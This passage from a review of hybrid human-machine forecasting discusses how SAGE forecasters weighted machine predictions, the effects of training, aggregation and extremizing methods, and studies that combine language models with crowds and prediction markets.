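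Under the model, people who see the same machine forecast should also disagree less. If everyone moves 14 percent of the way toward the same number, the variance, or spread, of their forecasts shrinks to α² of its original value, about 74 percent. The variance was 0.073 in one group and 0.052 in the other, which is 71 percent as large. Abeliuk and colleagues label the larger figure as the machine-forecast group's, but they describe a decrease, so the labels appear to be swapped.

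This agreement is only a partial check, because the researchers had also used the spread to estimate α. But it helps rule out the possibility that one person in seven copied the machine while everyone else ignored it. That would have given the same average weight but left the variance at about 0.063 or higher.

A more serious weakness is that Abeliuk and colleagues inferred other people's beliefs from the chart-only group. Those volunteers were more accurate even on questions where neither group had machine help, so the two groups may have started with different beliefs. They made separate estimates for more and less skilled forecasters, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

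The researchers measured forecasters' skill by their accuracy on 126 other questions that had no charts or machine forecasts. When the machine forecast did not support their existing view, the more skilled half gave it a weight of about 15 percent and the less skilled half about 7 percent. The more skilled half was also better at judging when the machine would help. They gave more weight to machine forecasts that turned out to be more accurate than most forecasts from the chart-only group, while the less skilled half showed no clear tendency to do so.

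People gave a machine forecast more weight when it agreed with them, meaning that it put even more probability on the answer they already preferred. Agreement raised the machine's weight by about 4 percentage points among skilled forecasters and 8 points among the others. People gave the machine less weight on harder questions and after its past forecasts had done badly. Together, these factors explained less than a fifth of the variation in the machine's weight.

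To find out whether people should have trusted the machine more, the researchers simulated forecasts that gave its predictions different weights. Giving the machine more weight improved accuracy when it was better than most people and reduced accuracy when it was worse, and the losses were larger than the gains. With machine forecasts of this quality, people were usually right to rely mainly on their own judgment.

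In the simulations, people also did better when they were better at telling which machine forecasts would help. Abeliuk and colleagues suggested showing forecasters how accurate the model was likely to be on each question. That would have been hard to do well, because SAGE's later attempt to predict when its models would beat the crowd was only slightly better than chance.

An α of 0.86 does not prove that people distrusted the machine. Forecasters will have an α close to 1 if they think the model is useless, but also if they never look at it, or if they have researched the question carefully and feel sure of the answer. People also tend to give too little weight to advice from other people, so some of the low weight that SAGE's forecasters gave the machine may have had nothing to do with its being an algorithm.

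### Training people to use machine forecasts

In the second trial, the SAGE team tested whether training would help. It randomly assigned some people to a lesson of about 30 minutes in their second active week. The lesson used a cartoon story to teach probability, explain how the models worked and show the dangers of trusting them too much or too little. The others read popular articles about forecasting that gave no advice on how to do it better.

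After the lesson, trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones, with a Cohen's d of 0.56 (the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person did better than about 71 percent of untrained people. The team also compared scores from before the lesson to check that the trained group had not been better from the start.

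People who saw an animated version of the lesson were more accurate than those who saw a static one. They also attempted about 5 percent more questions and made slightly more forecasts on each, so the animation may have helped partly by keeping people interested.

The training effect looks much larger than any difference between the display groups, although the figures may not use the same standard deviation. It also fits earlier evidence that short lessons can work. Chang, Chen and colleagues found in *Developing expert political judgment* that training of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent in four years of earlier tournaments sponsored by US intelligence. That training did not involve machine forecasts. Because SAGE's lesson taught probability and the use of models together, we cannot tell from its results whether people became better at using the machine or just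 at forecasting.

### Forecasting with a language-model assistant

SAGE forecasters could see a machine forecast but couldn't ask about it, whereas people using a language model can ask for the reasons behind a forecast, point out anything missing from it or test their own arguments. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of help in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online each forecast six quantities for the end of December, including the dollar-ruble exchange rate and the number of migrants arriving in Europe by sea.

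The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots. Two used GPT-4 Turbo, then one of the strongest models available, without internet access. One of these was told to reason like a superforecaster, and the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates, which made its advice unreliable. The control group's chatbot used an older, weaker model and was told not to make forecasts.

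People with the superforecasting assistant had errors 24 percent smaller than the control group's, and those with the unreliable assistant had errors 28 percent smaller. The difference between these two groups was not statistically significant, even though the unreliable assistant's own forecasts were much worse. For example, it overestimated the number of sea arrivals by 471 percent, compared with 20 percent for the superforecasting assistant.

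This odd result depended largely on a question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power on its network. Some people seem to have confused it with Bitcoin's price and entered figures that were far too low. People with the unreliable assistant seem to have made this mistake less often. Their median forecast was about 100,000 times as high as the other groups' and closer to the truth, but the researchers were unsure why. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant reduced errors by 41 percent and the unreliable one by 29 percent. The researchers chose to exclude the question only after seeing the data, so the figures that include it are the stricter test.

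The control group also had a chatbot, though a weaker one that would not forecast. The experiment therefore measures the advantage of a strong assistant over a weak one, and we can't tell from it how people would have done without an assistant.

In Schoenegger and colleagues' study, skilled and unskilled forecasters gained about equally from the superforecasting assistant. The estimated difference in benefit was 0.004 on the study's error scale (p = 0.951). This differs from SAGE's finding that machine forecasts helped mainly skilled people. However, Schoenegger and colleagues measured skill with only three short forecasting questions and people's guesses about how others would answer them, which is rough enough that they could easily have missed a real difference.

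In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) found much larger differences between individuals in a small pilot study. The 77 participants discussed questions from the prediction market Polymarket in teams of three, then made individual forecasts. Some teams had one of four language models and others had none. Ming used a Brier score from 0 to 100, on which a 50% forecast scores 25. She sorted the people with AI into three types by how they had worked.

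| Forecasts | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly accepted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used AI to check an existing guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

People with AI averaged about 13.6, only slightly better than the 14.7 for people without it and far worse than the models alone. Most of them would have done better by copying the machine exactly. The nine who reasoned back and forth with it did better than any of the four models, but Ming identified the types after the fact, so their way of working may not have caused their success. Teammates also discussed the same questions, so the study provides less independent evidence than 77 separate forecasters would.

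The checkers' result resembles the confirmation bias in SAGE. According to Ming's notes, they used the model to support their own reasoning rather than to challenge it. They scored worse than they would have by answering 50 percent every time.

Himmelstein and colleagues found that intelligence consistently predicted accuracy in HFC. In Ming's study, intelligence predicted accuracy less well among forecasters with AI (a correlation of 0.10) than among those without it (about 0.45). People who were better at seeing others' points of view tended to do better with AI, and there were weaker signs that curiosity and intellectual humility helped. The AI group had only 42 people, so these results are tentative and would need a larger study to confirm them.

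People may now give AI advice more weight than SAGE's volunteers gave its models. In a forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from an enterprise AI and 0.55 to advice from either a personal AI or a human expert, compared with 0.14 for SAGE's models. However, participants in the 2026 experiment made a forecast, received advice and then revised their answer, while SAGE displayed the machine forecast and left people to decide whether to use it. This difference in procedure may explain much of the gap, since people also gave the human expert's advice a high weight.

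Some people are still reluctant to use AI help. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), people who had done worse than language models on a set of decision tasks showed little interest in it, even after learning how well the models had done. Such reluctance does more harm as machines improve. The best AI systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters, so an ordinary forecaster who gave one of them a weight of only 14 percent would probably lose a lot of accuracy.

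Greater reliance on an assistant can also make a crowd less accurate. If many people consult the same one, they may all make the same mistake, which averaging their forecasts will not cancel out. Schoenegger and colleagues found a sign of this when they left out the Bitcoin question. Individuals with the unreliable assistant still had smaller errors than the control group (0.47 compared with 0.67), but their group's median forecast had a larger error (0.28 compared with 0.15). The assistant's own forecasts were too high on every question, so it may have pulled the whole group's forecasts upward. The superforecasting assistant did not have this effect, and the error of its group's median forecast was 0.11. With the Bitcoin question included, the median forecast of the unreliable assistant's group had the smallest error of the three, so measuring the risk would take a test with many more questions.

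## How human and machine forecasts were combined, and what that gained

SAGE first merged the human forecasts on a question into one, then used a formula to add the machine forecasts. Its final answer therefore included the machine forecasts even when forecasters ignored them. In the second trial, SAGE's best combined result was about 10 percent more accurate than the control group's best result, although adding the machine forecasts at the end contributed little of that gain.

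### Merging the human forecasts

Benjamin and colleagues describe a multi-step method in which software kept only the newest 40 percent of forecasts for each question, because older ones miss recent news. Among the forecasts it kept, the software gave exponentially less weight to the older ones.

It also gave forecasters more weight if they had been accurate before, if they revised their forecasts often and in small steps, and if they wrote long explanations with sources and figures.

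The software then corrected two opposite errors. Individuals tend to be overconfident, so it moved their forecasts toward an even split. The crowd's average tends to be underconfident, partly because each person knows only some of the evidence, so the software extremized it, moving it away from an even split. One common formula for either adjustment raises the odds to a power. A forecast of 70 percent has odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. A power of 1.2 raises the odds to 2.76, which is 73 percent, while a power of 0.8 lowers the forecast to 66 percent.

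Over the season, SAGE's best slot went from making the crowd's forecasts less extreme to making them slightly more extreme. It also weighted individual forecasters more unequally as evidence about their accuracy built up.

The team also tried more complex methods, including machine-learning models that used the wording of questions and explanations. Except for a model adapted from machine translation, these methods mostly did worse than the simple formula. They needed many resolved questions to learn from but had few in the first months.

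### Finding the skilled forecasters

Any method that favors skilled forecasters has to identify them first, and at the start of a season nobody has a track record. Himmelstein and colleagues tested how well an entry questionnaire could identify them instead. It included number puzzles, tests of statistical reasoning, questions about open-mindedness, and a political quiz on which people also rated their confidence. Together with age, gender and education, these measures explained 14 percent of the differences in accuracy between forecasters in the first trial. They explained 11 percent in the second, for which the researchers had cut the questionnaire from 106 items to 36.

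Once about 20 questions had resolved, what people had done so far predicted their later accuracy better than their test scores did. Among the volunteers, the best early predictor was the number of forecasts a person had made, which partly reflects how often they updated. After about 40 questions, past accuracy became the better predictor. Among the paid workers, who had similar weekly quotas, past accuracy was better from the start.

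Identifying skilled forecasters took longer in the second trial. After 80 resolved questions, the best statistical model explained 57 percent of the differences between volunteers but only 35 percent of those between paid workers. By then the volunteers in this analysis had made an average of 203 forecasts each on the resolved questions, compared with 34 for the paid workers. The program's plan to spread people over more questions therefore left less evidence about each person on any one question.

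The researchers then used their estimates of skill to weight forecasts on later questions. The table gives the resulting Brier scores (lower is better) on 64 questions from the first trial and 98 from the second. The estimates of past accuracy here account for how hard each question was and how much time remained before the deadline when people answered it.

| How the crowd was weighted | First trial | Second trial |
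|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 0.271 | 0.339 |
| By questionnaire results | 0.239 | 0.331 |
| By past accuracy | 0.238 | 0.324 |
| By both | 0.236 | 0.325 |

Weighting by skill cut the error by up to 13 percent for volunteers and about 4 percent for paid workers. For volunteers, the questionnaire alone provided most of the benefit. A simpler measure of past accuracy, which ignored how long before the deadline people had answered, did as well as any in the second trial (0.323). In the first trial it scored 0.251, achieving only about 60 percent of the fuller measure's improvement over equal weights.

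### Adding the machine forecast

SAGE's final combination included a machine forecast from Auto ARIMA, from the runner-up method in the M4 contest, or from a small neural network, depending on the pattern in the data series. This forecast was therefore not always the one people had seen on their screens.

At first the team set the machine's weight as a fraction of the whole crowd's weight, such as a quarter. Later, most slots gave the machine the same weight as a fixed number of average forecasters. In the best slot, that number was eight on time-series questions and four on other questions, where SAGE's models were less sophisticated.

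Changing the size of the crowd affects the two rules differently. Suppose the machine gives an event 80 percent, every human forecaster gives it 50 percent, and the software makes no other adjustments. If the machine's forecast has the weight of eight human forecasts and there are four human forecasters, the combined forecast is (8 × 80 + 4 × 50) / 12 = 70 percent. The table compares this with the earlier rule.

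| People at 50% | Machine counts as eight people | Machine gets a quarter of the crowd's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 56% |
| 40 | 55% | 56% |

Under the later rule, the machine forecast dominated when few people had answered a question and had little influence once many had. The machine also gained influence when the human forecasts were old or came mainly from people with poor records, because the software gave such forecasts less weight.

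### How much more accurate the hybrid was

These are the best scores from the second trial's 398 questions.

| Best slot | Control | SAGE | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 0.3398 | 0.3065 | 9.8% |
| Experimental | 0.3325 | 0.3052 | 8.2% |

The official result corresponds to a Cohen's d of 0.126, a gap of about an eighth of a standard deviation. On a question with two answers, that gap is like putting 61 percent on the correct answer instead of 59 percent. IARPA credits the program with a "10 percent increase in accuracy over baseline". The official scores are consistent with that claim, but IARPA does not name the baseline or the team.

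Benjamin and colleagues reran parts of the system on the season's data to find out where the gain came from. The table shows how much each version improved on the best official control slot.

| Forecasts combined by SAGE's method | Gain in Brier score | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Control group only | 0.010 | 31% |
| Control group and SAGE forecasters | 0.032 | 97% |
| Both groups and machine forecasts | 0.033 | 100% |

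Almost a third of the gain came from treating the control group's own forecasts differently. The SAGE team thinks its method differed mainly by extremizing less, especially early in the season. An evaluator could have made that change without any machine forecasts.

The largest step, from 31 to 97 percent, is harder to interpret because it has several possible causes. SAGE's best slot used the forecasts of both groups, 1,085 people in all, while the control group had 538, so some of the improvement could come from having twice as many people. SAGE's forecasters also had charts, and some had training or a personalized list of questions.

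Benjamin and colleagues concluded that machine models were key to the improvement, both when people saw the models' forecasts and when those forecasts were added to the final combination. Their best evidence comes from questions for which SAGE had its strongest model. On these, the combined forecasts of people who could see machine forecasts were 6 percent more accurate than those of people who could not. Adding machine forecasts to the final combination gained another 2 to 3 percent. Machine help did little for the average forecaster, but it could still produce the 6 percent gain because the skilled people who did benefit also had the most weight in the combination.

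The evidence is too weak to support such a strong conclusion. None of the effects at individual stages was statistically significant, and they apply only to questions with a machine forecast. If those were about 45 percent of all questions and had typical scores, the two effects together would reduce the overall error by roughly 4 percent, less than half the gap between SAGE and the control group. The team also identified the best slots after the season, so luck affected both scores in the main comparison.

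However, the breakdown may understate what the machines contributed, because it adds their forecasts after the human ones. Some people had already seen the machine forecasts, so their own forecasts included some of the same information. A fairer test would give two crowds of equal size the same aggregation method and let only one use machine forecasts.

### Forecasting more questions with the same people

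IARPA also aimed to save human effort, through what Goldstein called "analytic triage". Benjamin and colleagues considered this saving the main advantage of their system, ahead of its modest gain in accuracy.

To simulate a program with many more questions, they deleted the forecasts of randomly chosen people and combined the rest, with and without machine forecasts. They repeated this 20 times. Accuracy declined as the number of people fell, but it declined less when machine forecasts were included. This is expected, because the weighting rule counted the machine as eight forecasters, which gives it a larger share of the total weight when fewer people remain.

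The simulation covers only the questions for which SAGE had its strongest model. It also assumes that the remaining people would forecast as well as before. In a real expansion, the same people would divide their time among more questions and might do less research on each.

SAGE also saved effort by matching people with questions. A recommender system, like those online shops use to suggest products, ranked the open questions for each person. The rankings depended on how well the person had done on similar questions and which questions they and people like them had chosen. SAGE also promoted neglected questions and limited access to popular ones on which forecasters already agreed.

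The team compared people who received these recommendations with others whose lists depended only on deadlines and popularity. After about two months, the first group became consistently more accurate, and its advantage settled at around 7 percent. This difference was statistically significant, unlike the separate effects of the machine forecasts.

In a further simulation, the team tested how many human forecasts it could discard.

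| Strategy | Forecasts kept | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 0.397 |
| Drop forecasts at random | 62% | 0.402 |
| Drop the least accurate people as questions resolve | 61.4% | 0.376 |
| Also limit forecasts on popular questions | 37.8% | 0.375 |

Dropping weak forecasters produced nearly all the gain in accuracy. The limit on popular questions then eliminated almost a quarter of the original forecasts without reducing accuracy. SAGE's best slot already gave weak forecasters less weight. That may be why it scored much better than any of these strategies, and dropping weak forecasters might have helped it less.

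Under the random strategy, losing 38 percent of the forecasts made the score only 0.005 worse, so the crowd had more people than it needed. If the same holds for SAGE's best slot, doubling the crowd probably explains only part of the 0.022 that the slot gained by adding SAGE's forecasters to the control group. The program would also have needed far more questions, or far fewer people, for the machines' protection to matter much.

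### Combining language models with crowds and markets

Language models have made it possible to add a machine forecast to almost any question. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), an early test, compared the median forecast of 12 models with the human median on 31 questions from a tournament with 925 human forecasters. The two medians could not be distinguished in accuracy. Showing GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human median improved their accuracy by 17 to 28 percent, but a plain average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate than the models' updated forecasts.

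Those models are out of date, and the human crowd was a weak benchmark because the researchers recorded its forecasts within about two days of each question's opening. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares an average of language models with prediction markets, where traders keep reacting to news and to each other. The models' Brier score, for which lower is better, was about twice the markets'.

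A less accurate model can still improve a market's forecast. Tiwari and colleagues derive the condition for this. If g is the existing forecast, f is the model's and y is the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not), the best weight for the model is:

λ = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²]

E stands for the average over many questions. The top of the fraction measures whether the market tends to be too high when the model is below it and too low when the model is above it. If so, the model should get some weight even if its own forecasts are worse. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that repeats information already reflected in the other forecasts.

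The four small models that Tiwari and colleagues tested were all less accurate than the existing forecasts, but adding them reduced the error by 3.35 percent. The method learned from resolved questions how much weight to give each model for each source of forecasts.

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a stronger system, which searches for news, makes ten forecasts and uses another model to resolve disagreements between them. It also extremizes much more than SAGE did, turning a forecast of 70 percent into about 81 percent. Its developers compared its forecasts with market prices, both in busy prediction markets and on a set of ForecastBench questions. *ForecastGym* (2026) reports a more recent test that blended the average forecast of four models with market prices at fixed weights.

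The table uses a Brier scale from 0 to 1, half of HFC's.

| Test | Market or other existing forecast | Language model | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari and colleagues, all sources | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.073 |
| *AIA Forecaster*, busy markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 |
| *AIA Forecaster*, ForecastBench markets | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| *ForecastGym*, model weight of 20% | 0.176 | 0.219 | 0.179 |

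The combination beat the better of its two parts in the first two tests but not in the others. The ForecastBench result is weak evidence against combining, because the system's forecast had probably already used the market price. Its score of 0.075 matches its score when it could see the price, and without the price it scored 0.085. Using both sources therefore did beat using either alone, but adding the price again did not help. That test also had only 76 questions.

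The *ForecastGym* result is a clearer failure. Giving the models a weight of 50 percent produced a Brier score of 0.189, worse than a weight of 20 percent. The Brier score of a blend is a quadratic function of the weight, so we can estimate the scores at other weights from these figures. By that estimate, even a very small weight would not have helped at the last point when the researchers compared the forecasts. Over all the points they tested, the market and the 20 percent blend scored almost the same, at 0.199 and 0.200 respectively.

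Combining a person with a machine can fail for the same reason. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that, in a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, the best human and the best model together ranked the ventures less accurately than the model alone. Larger groups of people and models also did worse than that model. These combinations used simple rules instead of learning how much weight to give each forecaster, so better weights might have avoided some of the loss of accuracy.

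The gain from combining two forecasts also depends on whether they are independent. When Tiwari and colleagues let a model see the existing forecast first, the potential gain from combining the two fell by about half. SAGE showed many people a machine forecast and then combined their forecasts with a machine forecast, which may be one reason this last step gained so little. *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, a research review, finds that human-machine combinations often improve accuracy but that researchers still need better ways to handle forecasts that share errors.

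Language models seem to improve forecasts most where human participation is lower. In Tiwari and colleagues' study, adding them reduced errors by about 5 percent on Manifold, a market that uses play money, and by nearly 7 percent on the crowd platform INFER. On Polymarket, where traders bet real money, the reduction was 0.6 percent and could easily have been due to chance. Across markets and crowds, the models' combined weight fell from 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the least participation to 0.03 in the quarter with the most. SAGE's rule of counting the machine as eight people similarly gave the machine less weight as more people made forecasts.

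The same study included 520 questions of the kind SAGE's machines handled best, with forecasts from a group of statistical models including ARIMA and exponential smoothing. Adding the language models reduced the error by 2.7 percent. The overall gain is still uncertain. On 1,173 later questions set aside as a check, the improvement was nearly as large as in the main test, but the margin of error included zero.
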